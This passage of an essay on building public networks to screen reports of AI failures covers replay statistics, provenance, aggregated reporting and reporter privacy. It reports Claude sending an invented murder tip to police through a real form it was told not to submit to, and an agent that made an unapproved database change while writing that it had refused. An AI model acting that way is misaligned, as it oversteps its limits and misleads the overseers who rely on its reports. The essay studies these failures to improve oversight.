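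The website recorded the tip, but the email announcing it was marked as spam and never reached the center that vets tips. No detective made the comparison, and according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), no one at the department reviewed the tip.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds it while reviewing old test records | 72 |
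| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police, by the department's account | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

According to its own report, Anthropic informed the department on October 8. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police said their safeguards had limited the impact, but that it was no less serious for an AI to present invented information as coming from someone who knew about a homicide.

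Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behavior it found into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have. It says the cases had "minimal real-world impact." Anthropic thought that Claude had apparently written the tip as example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

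That explanation may well be right, but it would not have helped the police, who received a first-person account with no sign that it came from a test. The description "minimal" is also accurate only because the email didn't reach an investigator. Nothing at Anthropic stopped the tip, and somebody might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

The spam filter correctly rejected this tip, but one correct rejection is very little evidence of the filter's accuracy. The police learned what was in the spam folder only because Anthropic told them. If a frightened witness had sent a short, anonymous and true tip that night, it could have gone to the same folder, and no company would have called the police about it.

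A public form can now receive false reports that no human decided to send. curl's maintainers could hope to discourage people who wanted money by ending the reward and threatening ridicule. Claude was finishing a task, so neither measure would have made any difference. Novaknown, relaying press reports, describes 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents also wrongly sent through a State Department form, all of them incomplete and none processed.

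### The PHP flaws were real

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Researchers had used AI to work out how attackers could use the flaws to break into web servers.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the discovery. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI found the flaws first. But *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) says that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif built working attacks with help from AI. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small group of maintainers already knew. AI's main contribution was probably to show that a known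 weakness was dangerous.

The flaws Calif reported were undoubtedly real. Calif had built attacks that worked, which is much better evidence than a second AI's opinion. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the fixes came out. Whittaker suggests that the attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found the flaws independently. Their attempts would corroborate Calif's report only if they had not stolen the details. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months coordinating with the largest web hosts so that they could protect their servers before the public announcement. Whittaker credits this with preventing a first wave of mass break-ins.

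If PHP's maintainers had refused to read anything written with AI, they would have thrown away one of the most important reports they ever received. AI authorship was never proof that a report was false, and it becomes weaker evidence as more honest people use AI. Here are two invented situations:

| | False reports written with AI | Genuine reports written with AI | Result of rejecting all AI-written reports |
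|---|---|---|---|
| Few honest reporters use AI | 70% | 5% | Removes 70% of false reports, with a miss rate of 5% |
| Most honest reporters use AI | 95% | 80% | Removes 95% of false reports, with a miss rate of 80% |

The rule is crude but tempting in the first situation and would be very harmful in the second, even though AI is writing a larger share of the false reports than before. It would be especially unfair to people who use AI to write in a second language or explain a problem in technical terms. The rule also assumes that screeners can tell who used AI, which curl's maintainers could not do by asking.

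### Making false reports more expensive

If screeners can't tell who wrote a report, they can try to make a careless one cost more to send. Whether someone gains by sending a report depends on four things:

expected gain = p × R − (1 − p) × D − c

Here p is the chance that the screeners accept the report, R is the reward, D is a deposit that the sender loses if the report is rejected, and c is the cost of preparing it. AI has brought c close to zero. In this invented example, the reward is $1,000. A careless sender submits an AI-written report without reading it, while an honest newcomer spends several hours investigating a flaw that is probably real.

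| | Careless sender | Honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 1% | 60% |
| Cost of preparing the report | $1 | $100 |
| Expected gain with the reward | $9 | $500 |
| Expected gain with the reward and a $50 deposit | −$40.50 | $480 |
| Expected gain with neither | −$1 | −$100 |

Few people would spend hours writing a plausible report for a 1% chance of a reward, worth $10 on average. AI removes most of that work, so a careless sender has reason to take the same chance a hundred times.

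Ending rewards removes the careless sender's profit, but it costs that sender only $10 per report and the newcomer $600. A loss of $1 won't discourage somebody who wants to be known for finding a flaw in famous software. curl's decision was still reasonable, because its maintainers had little time and the cheaper remedies had failed. Most people who report AI incidents expect no payment, so there is usually no reward to remove.

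**Deposits** are better targeted. The $50 deposit costs the careless sender $49.50 on average and the newcomer $20. But the newcomer must have $50 to spare and trust strangers to return it. The bigger difficulty is that p is the chance that screeners believe a report, and they may not believe a true one. Suppose a user truthfully reports a private chat that nobody can verify, and the screeners accept only 10% of such reports. The deposit then costs the user $45 on average, nearly as much as it costs the careless sender. A deposit also requires people to put up money to report an incident that may have just harmed them.

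**Requiring a working demonstration** suits software, because a maintainer can run the attack and see whether it succeeds, regardless of who or what wrote the code. But the rule can also leave real bugs unfixed. In the PHP case, the researchers in 2024 had found real bugs but had no working attack, and the bugs stayed in place for two more years. A newcomer is even less likely to be able to build a working attack, although AI is making that easier. It would be better to move reports with a demonstration to the front of the queue and keep the others on file, so that someone can look at them again when methods improve.

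**Using the reporter's history** saves time for established contributors, as Safecast does for devices with more than 10 approved uploads. Honest newcomers wait longer, and may wait much longer if the queue is full of AI-written reports. One person can also run many accounts, as the researchers did on Waze, and build a good record for each before using it. Most people who report an AI incident will probably do so only once, so they will always be newcomers.

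Requiring an account would probably have stopped the Philadelphia tip, since Anthropic had forbidden Claude to create one or log in. It would also have stopped some murder witnesses, who have good reasons to stay anonymous, from sending tips. For a police tip line, that harm outweighs the benefit, and having a person check each tip before anyone acts on it is much better.

Automated screening requires no extra work from an honest newcomer at the time of reporting, which makes it attractive to networks with few staff. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation told Reuters that bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. But automated screening may reject a newcomer's report without the newcomer ever finding out. A filter that judges how a report is written will also favor fluent reports, which AI can easily produce. Software that tests a report's claims is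 more promising. It can check whether the code mentioned in the report exists, or run an attached demonstration in isolation, and then pass the result to a person. Such software can test far less in a report of a private conversation with a chatbot.

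## Screening public reports of AI failures

Usually only the user sees a chatbot's bad answer. A bomber crossing New England in 1942 would have passed several observer posts, and more than one volunteer can measure radiation on the same contaminated road in Fukushima. A chatbot's failure is harder to confirm because the chatbot chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly a minute later. After the company updates the model, the failure may never happen again.

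AI failures are, however, easier to check than older kinds of report in two ways. A chat leaves a written record, while most bird sightings leave none beyond the observer's own. Anyone with access to the AI system can also ask it the same question again, whereas the Air Force could not repeat a sighting of a Soviet bomber.

### Which practices carry over

| Practice | Networks that used it | Use for a private chat |
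|---|---|---|
| Compare several accounts of one event | Ground Observer Corps, Waze | Rarely possible, but staff can compare separate chats with the same system |
| Observe the same thing again | Safecast, eBird | Yes, by running the prompt again |
| Ask the reporter for more evidence | eBird, Safecast, VAERS | Yes, if the reporter left contact details |
| Check reports against outside records | Ground Observer Corps, VAERS | Only if the AI company cooperates |
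| Flag whatever is unusual for the place or season | eBird, Safecast | Only for sorting, since new failures are unusual by definition |
| Trust people with good records | eBird, Safecast, Waze | Seldom, because most people will report once |
| Accept everything and look for patterns | VAERS | Yes, with figures on how many people use the system |
| Stage an event to see who notices | Ground Observer Corps | Yes, with planted reports |

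Checking reports against expected limits and contributors' track records saves eBird and Safecast a great deal of work, but these practices are among the least useful for screening reports of AI failures. An AI reporting line will have to put more effort into each report than a bird database does. It can keep the work manageable by doing the quickest checks first and the more laborious ones only on the reports that remain.

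### A report of a dangerous dose

In a hypothetical case, a father asks a chatbot how many milliliters of a fever medicine to give his daughter, and it answers 20. The package says 2, so he gives her 2 and reports the chatbot's answer to a public network. His daughter is fine, so journalists are unlikely to cover the story, and the AI Incident Database would probably reject it.

The form has to get enough from the father to make his report checkable before he gives up. According to Longpre and colleagues, developers need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it (a website, say, or another company's app) and the person's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name. The father probably knows the app's name but not the model version. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template that lets people mark dates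 and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown. People should have the same options for the model version, which the template makes a required field. A wrong guess is worse than a blank, because staff may then test the wrong model. The company can look up the version itself if it has the app and the time of the chat.

Five required questions would be enough for a first report:

1. What did you ask, and what did the system answer?
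2. Which app or website did you use?
3. When did it happen?
4. Did anyone act on the answer or get hurt?
5. Was this your own conversation, somebody else's, or something you saw online?

If the answer to the fourth question is yes, the page should show the number for poison control or the emergency services before any other questions. The fifth question is a very easy way to catch rumors, since most people who pass one on are honest about where they heard it. The father's theory about the cause should go in an optional box. Sidhu and colleagues likewise tell reporters to describe what the system did and to "avoid causal explanations."

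Other questions can depend on the earlier answers. Longpre and colleagues' form has 6 required fields and can expand to 30, so only people with a relevant case see the detailed questions. For example, a report about medicine could lead to a question about the product's strength. The template from Sidhu and colleagues also gives each case a number, so the father could file a two-minute report tonight and add the full conversation tomorrow.

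### Counting sources as well as reports

Suppose the network has 40 reports about this chatbot and drug doses. Thirty-one include the same screenshot, and four link to a news story about that screenshot. The other five, including the father's, describe the reporters' own conversations. Staff should record 40 reports but no more than six apparently independent sources. Six may be too many, because one person could have written several of the five.

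Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe a workable method of grouping duplicate reports. They collected 602 candidate records of failures and security flaws in AI agents (systems that take actions as well as write text). To find duplicates, they looked for matching identifiers, shared sources or quotations, the same company and date, and similar titles. A person reviewed every proposed match. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records, and kept a list of every merge so that others could check them.

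Keeping that list is especially important for chatbots, because staff will often be unsure whether two reports belong together. The father's conversation and another parent's are separate events, but they may have the same cause. A network can group them for investigation and still count them as two. If staff later learn that the parents used different models, they can split the group.

Grouping reports can greatly change the count. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries about chatbots and self-harm for 2025, including three safety tests and three stories about general trends. After removing the general stories and the duplicates, they had three individual cases.

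Merging duplicates does not remove every kind of dependence among reports. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24% of the records in which a generative AI agent had acted, but in 40% when they left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records. Although each record described a different event or flaw, a few prolific publishers, many of them presumably more interested in demonstrating flaws than in recording harm, had lowered the overall share.

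### Screenshots, shared links and logs

The next task is to establish provenance, meaning where the father's evidence came from and whether anybody altered it.

A screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can edit the text of a web page and capture the result. Even an authentic screenshot can mislead. If the father had first written, "Let's play a game where you get every number wrong," a screenshot of the last answer would not show it. Staff should ask for the whole conversation.

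Some chatbots let users create a link to a copy of the conversation on the company's website. This copy is much harder to forge, because the text comes from the company's servers. But it may omit things that affected the answer, such as standing instructions in the user's settings or details saved from earlier chats. The father could also delete the link, so staff should save the page when they receive the link.

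The provider's log is the best record of what the chatbot wrote and can include the model version and hidden instructions, but it can't show whether the child took the medicine.

A complete and authentic transcript can still be wrong about what an AI agent did. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested agents on office tasks and compared the database before and after each run. One family of models made a change without the required approval but wrote that it had refused. Anyone who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. A report about an agent therefore needs evidence of what changed, such as a missing file or a sent email.

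Missing provenance is no reason to reject the father's report at this point, because he may have closed the window before he thought of saving anything. Without provenance, screening the report depends more on the next check.

### Running the question again

Replay means running the same prompt on the same system to see whether the failure recurs. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

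1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The part in parentheses is the chance that a single run goes well. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n runs go well, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one does not.

| How often the failure occurs | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of runs | 16% | 83% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% of runs | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
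| 0.01% of runs | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

A staff member who asks the chatbot the father's question once and gets the right answer learns almost nothing. The first row comes from Khurdi's experiment. The most capable model there did damage on one of 20 tasks, and in 5 of 32 runs of that task, so a single run of it would not have shown the problem 84% of the time. Across 2,128 runs of nine models, Khurdi found no task on which a model did damage every time.

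Some failures are much rarer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a test of 313 harmful requests, with 10,000 answers to each. Depending on the model, 6 to 60 times as many requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts as in a single attempt.

A clean result can still miss a rare failure. If 300 runs all go well, staff can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. (For large n, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.) By the same formula, a chatbot that gave the dangerous dose 0.5% of the time would have about a 22% chance of passing all 300 runs. If 100,000 parents a month asked it similar questions, about 500 would get a dangerous answer.

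A replay of a true report can also fail because the company has updated the model since the father used it, perhaps after someone else complained. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reconstructed 108 reported incidents and found that current models still repeated many of them. But one newer model caused no harm in five cases that at least four earlier models had repeated. Someone who tested only the newer model might have concluded that those five reports were false. The father's earlier messages, settings or location, which staff may not know, could also have affected the answer. The right label after a failed replay is "not reproduced," with the date, the model version and the number of runs.

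A successful replay is much more informative, but a person has to read the results, because software that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would flag about three in 300 even if the chatbot made no mistakes. Staff should also ask the question again with a change, such as adding the strength of the medicine, to find out what triggers the error.

Suppose the chatbot answers 20 milliliters in 4 of 300 runs, and a person confirms all four. The network then has its own evidence of a dangerous fault, so it hardly matters whether the father invented his conversation.

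### What a second check is worth

Replay is valuable partly because it does not rely on anything the reporter supplied. In the earlier invented example, screeners passed 90% of the genuine reports and 5% of the false ones. Now add a second check with the same error rates, which makes its mistakes independently of the first:

| | Genuine reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
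| Passed the first check | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Passed both checks | 162 | About 25 | 87% |

The second check handles only 670 reports, so it can be slower and more expensive. Adding it raises the share of genuine reports missed from 10% to 19%, because each check rejects a tenth of the genuine reports that reach it. Keeping the rejected reports and reviewing them again would recover some of the genuine ones.

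Most of the improvement disappears if both checks can make the same mistake. Suppose that 300 of the 490 false reports repeat one forged screenshot, and that the second check passes a report if other people describe the same failure. All 300 will pass, because each appears to confirm the others. If the check still stops 95% of the remaining 190, about 310 false reports get through alongside the 162 genuine ones, and precision is 34%.

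When 300 people report the same screenshot of a chatbot's answer, staff may mistake their reports for independent evidence, and more reporters would make this worse. Staff can prevent it by grouping reports by source before they look for agreement, so that they investigate the screenshot once. Entering the same prompt into the chatbot again would help too, since its answers don't depend on how many people have shared the screenshot.

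### Expert review

Replay can show that the chatbot sometimes answers 20 milliliters, but someone who knows about medicines has to decide whether that dose is dangerous. In this case, a pharmacist notices that the medicine comes in two strengths. Twenty milliliters is the right dose of the weak syrup but ten times too much of the concentrated drops the father had. The chatbot's mistake was to answer without asking which one he was using. This finding is more useful than "the chatbot gets doses wrong" because the company can see what to fix.

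Experts find other reports much harder to judge. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected from chatbot users and people close to them. The researchers removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, which reduced the total from 237 to 185. Two raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third settled disagreements.

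Before the third rater stepped in, the first two agreed in 70.8% of reports on whether delusions were present. Cohen's kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They always agreed on whether a report described a death by suicide. The raters were reading brief accounts written after the event, which often made it clear that someone had died but not how firmly a person had believed something strange.

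A network should therefore have two people rate the hard cases separately and record their disagreement. It should also collect better evidence. The Human Line Project's form for friends and relatives had no field for a transcript, and the researchers received no contact details, so they could not ask follow-up questions. They rightly presented their findings as a preliminary signal, not an estimate of how common these harms are.

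### A lower bar for severe harm

The father's report deserves attention long before all these checks are complete. A simple rule is to investigate a report if:

chance that it is genuine × cost of missing it > cost of investigating it

Suppose an investigation costs $100 of staff time. If missing a genuine report of a rude answer does $200 of harm, staff should investigate only if the report is at least 50% likely to be genuine. If missing a genuine report of a dangerous dose does $100,000 of harm, a 0.1% chance is enough. Since 2% of reports in the example are genuine, even an unscreened report of a dangerous dose is worth investigating.

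The low bar applies to looking into a report, and perhaps to sending the company a private warning marked "unverified." Accusing the company in public should require much more evidence, because a false accusation does harm. Staff should also judge severity from the facts in the report. If senders choose the rating, every report will soon be rated "critical," as happened at curl.

This rule favors dramatic events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyzed 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and found that reporting already favored sudden harms that suited a lawsuit or news story over private or gradual ones. A child who slowly stops seeing friends may never prompt a report that looks urgent. A network can notice that kind of harm only by looking at many reports together.

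### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a standing mechanism in which an administrator acts on patterns in many people's reports about one AI system, as VAERS staff do for vaccines. When they wrote in June 2025, they knew of no public equivalent for AI in mainstream use.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a closer precedent than the AI Incident Database, which collects separate events involving any AI system. The bureau forwards complaints to banks and requires them to respond, but it concentrates on resolving each complaint rather than analyzing them together. Academics have done that analysis and found worrying trends.

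What the reports can achieve depends on who collects them. A company that collects reports about its own chatbot has the most information and can fix the problem directly, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside group knows little beyond what people tell it and has to rely on publicity or legal pressure. A hospital that uses an AI note-taking program is in between, since it could collect reports of mistakes from its staff, along with the original notes and their corrections, and tell doctors when not to use the program.

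A companion paper by Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, supplies a statistical test for finding groups that report harm unusually often. The test flags a group if:

group's share of reports > β × group's share of users

Suppose 10% of the chatbot's users write to it in Spanish, and the network sets β at 2. The network will flag Spanish speakers if there is enough evidence that they send more than 20% of the reports about drug doses. This test compares a group's share of reports with its share of users, whereas VAERS's proportional reporting ratio compares reports with other reports.

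Checking after every report would let the network act early, but anyone who checks an ordinary statistical test often enough will eventually see a chance pattern. One version of the test avoids this problem by treating the evidence as a series of bets. In a simplified form, the network starts with an imaginary $1. Each report from a Spanish speaker multiplies the money by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8.

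If exactly 20% of reports come from Spanish speakers, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bets make no profit on average. The chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the network keeps checking. If half the reports come from Spanish speakers, each pair of reports multiplies the money by 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44, and the total passes $100 after about 26 reports. A network that tested ten groups this way would have at most a 10% chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them. The real test also adjusts the size of the bets as it goes.

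The researchers tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β at 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. The result is impressive, but the test only identified who was affected. The researchers already knew to look at myocarditis because doctors had noticed the problem.

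A flag shows that a group reports unusually often, which is not the same as being harmed unusually often. If b is the most that a group's ratio of reports to actual harm can exceed the average, then:

group's risk compared with the average ≥ β ÷ b

With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. But nobody can learn b from the reports alone, and a bad guess can lead to serious errors. In a simulation with real mortgage applications, the researchers looked for groups in which financially healthy people were refused loans unusually often. They assumed, however, that the applicants with the weakest finances complained the most. With β at 1.6, the fastest version of the test flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 5% above normal. The betting version needed about six times as many reports, but it flagged groups whose true risk averaged 71% above normal.

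The basic test also assumes that reports are independent, so a rumor on one Spanish-language forum could trigger a flag. And the network needs to know what share of users write in Spanish, which the company may not disclose. A flag is most useful for deciding where to look next. Here, staff could replay the father's question 300 times each in Spanish and English to test the suspicion without relying on who had complained.

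### If the companies have the logs, why ask the public?

An AI company can read exactly what the chatbot wrote to the father and search millions of other chats for the same mistake. An outside network has to rely on screenshots and guesses about the model version, so it may not add anything to what the company can find.

A company needs reports from the public, partly because it has to know what to look for in its own records. A log of the father's chat shows a polite question and a confident answer, and software that can't see the package may find nothing wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were operational problems, so the figure may be quite different for harmful answers. Some harm also happens entirely outside the chat, and the company will learn of it only if somebody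 reports it.

Wei and Heim found that some developers had no channel for the public to report harm, and that existing forms did not always capture what had happened. A company that collects reports can choose not to disclose an embarrassing pattern in them. No single company can see when its competitors' chatbots make the same mistake with the same medicine.

The objection is right about individual cases. Without the log, an outside network often can't establish whether a conversation took place, and it should say so. If the father agrees, the company should have to say whether the conversation exists, whether his copy matches it and which model version wrote the answer. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logs that include the version and reveal any unauthorized change, which would make the company's answers easier to trust. Companies could also let users download conversations with a digital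 signature, a code that anyone can use to check that the text came from the company and hasn't been altered. The father could then prove what the chatbot wrote without the company's help.

Neither remedy works for a model that people run on their own computers, where there may be no company log. Replay is easier for these models, though, because the old version doesn't disappear when a new one comes out.

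### Planting test reports

The network's staff still need to know how many genuine reports they reject, and rechecking a small random sample of the rejected ones would probably not reveal this. They can plant reports they already know to be true, just as the Air Force flew its own planes past the observers.

Somebody outside the screening team could take 100 failures that staff have already reproduced and write them up as new reports. If screeners reject 10, the estimated miss rate is 10%, and the true figure is probably between 5% and 18%. Planting false reports too would show how many of them get through. These should include a simulated rumor, made up of 20 differently worded reports based on one fake screenshot, to test whether staff count it as one source or 20.

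The planted reports have to resemble real ones. If an expert writes them all in clear paragraphs with a full transcript attached, the screeners will do better on the test than on an ordinary day. Some should have spelling mistakes, a missing date or no evidence except the reporter's memory. Screeners should know that the network plants reports, but not which ones. Staff must remove the planted reports before counting anything or passing cases to a company, so that no one mistakes them for real incidents.

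### Telling reporters what happened

Ground Observer Corps volunteers resigned when nobody told them the results of exercises. Most people who report an AI failure will not be regular volunteers, but the father is more likely to answer a pharmacist's question about the bottle if he knows somebody has read his report. Once the administrator has identified a problem, Dai and colleagues suggest contacting the people who noticed it.

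The reporter should get a case number immediately and a short message whenever the status changes. He would learn that his report was useful from a message such as "We asked the same question 300 times and got the dangerous answer four times." If the replay found nothing, the message could read "We could not reproduce this, and we have kept your report," which is accurate and does not accuse him of lying. The message could also include a request for any missing information, such as the earlier part of the conversation.

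Feedback helps dishonest reporters too. Someone who learns that software rejected a report for reusing a known screenshot will make a new screenshot next time. The network can tell every reporter the outcome and what further evidence would help, but keep the details of its fraud checks private.

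## Protecting the people who report AI failures

The network has to keep the father's contact details to ask him about the bottle and tell him what it found. Anything it keeps can leak, including the conversation he attached. He has little to fear from a leak, since he asked a sensible question and gave his daughter the right dose, but some reporters have much more to lose.

### What a report can give away

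In another hypothetical case, a maternity nurse asks a public chatbot to summarize a patient's notes, and the summary leaves out her penicillin allergy. He notices in time and reports the mistake. His transcript contains the patient's medical history, which she never agreed to share. It also shows that he broke his hospital's rules by pasting her notes into the chatbot.

A transcript can also include things its sender has forgotten about. Questions about a debt or a divorce may come a few lines before the dangerous answer, and a screenshot may show the account's email address. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) includes a screenshot of ChatGPT saving a detail about a user without an explicit request, so an answer in one chat may reveal something the user said in another.

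The nurse leaves his name off the report. It says only that he works nights on a maternity ward, that the patient had triplets last weekend, and that he was translating for her from Portuguese. These invented numbers show how quickly the possibilities narrow:

| What a reader knows | Nurses who fit |
|---|---|
| Works on a maternity ward in the state | 3,000 |
| Was on nights last weekend | 700 |
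| Works where the triplets were born | 5 |
| Speaks Portuguese | 1 |

His colleagues would recognize him immediately, and a stranger could start tracing him from a local newspaper's story about the triplets. The same details also identify the patient.

AI can now cheaply identify people from anonymized text. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. AI with web search matched six of those 24 to specific publications, some of which were theses with only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) later identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection, though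 not every match was certain.

Some scientists interviewed by an AI had criticized colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules. In several cases, the AI's follow-up questions drew out details that together identified the person, though no single answer did. A good reporting form would have the same effect, because it collects the details needed to investigate a failure.

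Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release and that it had advised them not to share identifying information. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." Relying on people to leave out identifying information is a poor model for a reporting network, because a nurse can't properly describe an AI failure without giving some details that identify him. If he expects his hospital to find out, he probably won't report it. Wei and Heim warn that a lack of confidentiality can also affect which kinds of incidents people report.

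### How NASA protects pilots

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

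The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. It soon asked NASA to receive the reports, because people would be more willing to write to an agency that couldn't punish them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how it works:

1. The reporter fills in a form, nearly always online. One part of it, the identification strip, holds the person's name and contact details.
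2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts an organization that can fix the problem.
4. Analysts group reports of the same event and may telephone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter with a time stamp and keeps no copy.
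6. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or the people named in the report. Selected reports then go into a public database.
7. NASA destroys the original.

Once NASA has finished processing a report, neither a hacker nor a court can get the reporter's name from the agency. The name is more exposed while analysts are still working on the report, although NASA's *Supporting Statement* says the agency can withhold it from public records requests. The FAA wrote in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

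Federal regulations forbid the FAA to use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still take action, but it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if:

- the violation was accidental
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
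- the person can prove that they reported it to NASA within 10 days.

The returned strip supplies that proof, so the pilot has the evidence and NASA has nothing to leak.

NASA now generally gets over 10,000 reports a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. About 76% came from airline and air taxi pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers, and another 16% from general aviation pilots. Most of these people work in aviation professionally and know which details matter.

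In 2025 NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, 85% of them forwarded by airlines from their own reporting systems, so the volume is weaker evidence of trust in NASA than it seems. Those airlines presumably know who wrote many of the reports, so NASA's promise of confidentiality mainly protects these reporters from the FAA. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each.

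An AI network could copy the separation from regulators and the early deletion of names, but not the waiver. The FAA can waive penalties because it imposes them, whereas the nurse is afraid of his hospital, and only the hospital can promise not to discipline him.

The exception for accidents would also work badly for AI. NASA can pass on reports of crashes because aviation has a separate agency that investigates them. The United States has no such agency for AI, and a network that refused to protect reports of deaths would turn away some of the families it most needs to hear from.

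### How "Did You Feel It?" groups the public's reports

The US Geological Survey (USGS) needs far less from each reporter. Since 1999, its "Did You Feel It?" website has asked people what happened around them during an earthquake. By 2019, it had collected more than five million responses, including over 146,000 about one earthquake in Virginia, according to *USGS “Did You Feel It?”* (2020).

A person gives a location and answers questions such as whether objects fell off shelves. Name, email address and telephone number are optional, though USGS warns that without them it may be unable to verify a response. Software groups responses into squares 1 or 10 kilometers on each side and averages the answers to each question within a square. It multiplies each average by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a total, S, and calculates the strength of the shaking:

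intensity = 3.40 × ln(S) − 4.38

Suppose three people in a square respond. All felt the earthquake, which adds 5 points, and their descriptions of the shaking and their reactions add another 5. Two of the three saw objects rattle or fall, which adds 3.3. Only one has pictures on the wall, and they moved, which adds 2. The total, S, is 15.3, and the intensity is 4.9. Without the answer about the pictures, the intensity would be 4.4.

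USGS publishes the 4.9 and the number of people who responded, but not the individual answers. Researchers can request these, with names removed and locations made less precise. Unlike NASA, USGS keeps the questionnaire data indefinitely. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018) identifies the main risk as someone discovering who a respondent was and where they were during an earthquake.

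The published method for mapping earthquake reports sets no minimum number of responses per map square, so the figure for a square can describe a single household. This hardly matters for earthquakes, because few people mind if a neighbor learns that the pictures on their walls moved. A map of people whose chatbots had encouraged self-harm would need much stricter rules to protect their privacy.

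Grouping reports by location also works because an earthquake shakes everyone nearby. The software leaves out any square whose intensity is more than three units from the value expected from the earthquake's size and distance. Nobody can make a similar prediction for chatbot failures in a town, and location is usually irrelevant to them. An AI network would do better to group reports by model, type of failure and month.

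### Choosing how much to know about reporters

| | Anonymous | Pseudonymous | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff ask questions? | Only if the reporter comes back to check a case page | Yes, through the account | Yes, by phone or email |
| Can they spot someone who repeatedly sends false reports? | Only from the reports themselves | Until the person opens another account | Yes, if they verify identities |
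| Can the reporter withdraw the report? | Only with a code issued at the start | Yes, through the account | Yes, while the network can still match the person to the report |
| What could a court order reveal? | No name, but perhaps an internet address | An email address or login records | The name |

NASA's system keeps reporters' names confidential at first, so analysts can ask them questions. It later removes the names, which makes the reports nearly anonymous and leaves none for a court to demand. NASA therefore has no easy way to recognize someone who sends false reports year after year.

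A lasting pseudonym protects people less than it used to, because AI agents can combine clues from everything written under it. Lermen and colleagues tested such agents on profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and other direct identifiers. The agents correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the identifications they made were correct. These users were easier to identify than most because they had all linked their accounts to their real names. Someone who reports one chatbot failure also leaves far fewer clues than a regular forum user. Still, a network should give people a new pseudonym for each report unless they ask to keep the old one.

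For most reports, the network should keep the reporter's name confidential and delete it on a fixed date. People who are afraid to give their names should be able to report anonymously and receive a code for a private case page, where staff can leave questions. Proving that reports come from different people, as Waze needed to do, would require more information about the reporters, so the network should ask for it only when it suspects a coordinated campaign.

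### Removing details from a transcript

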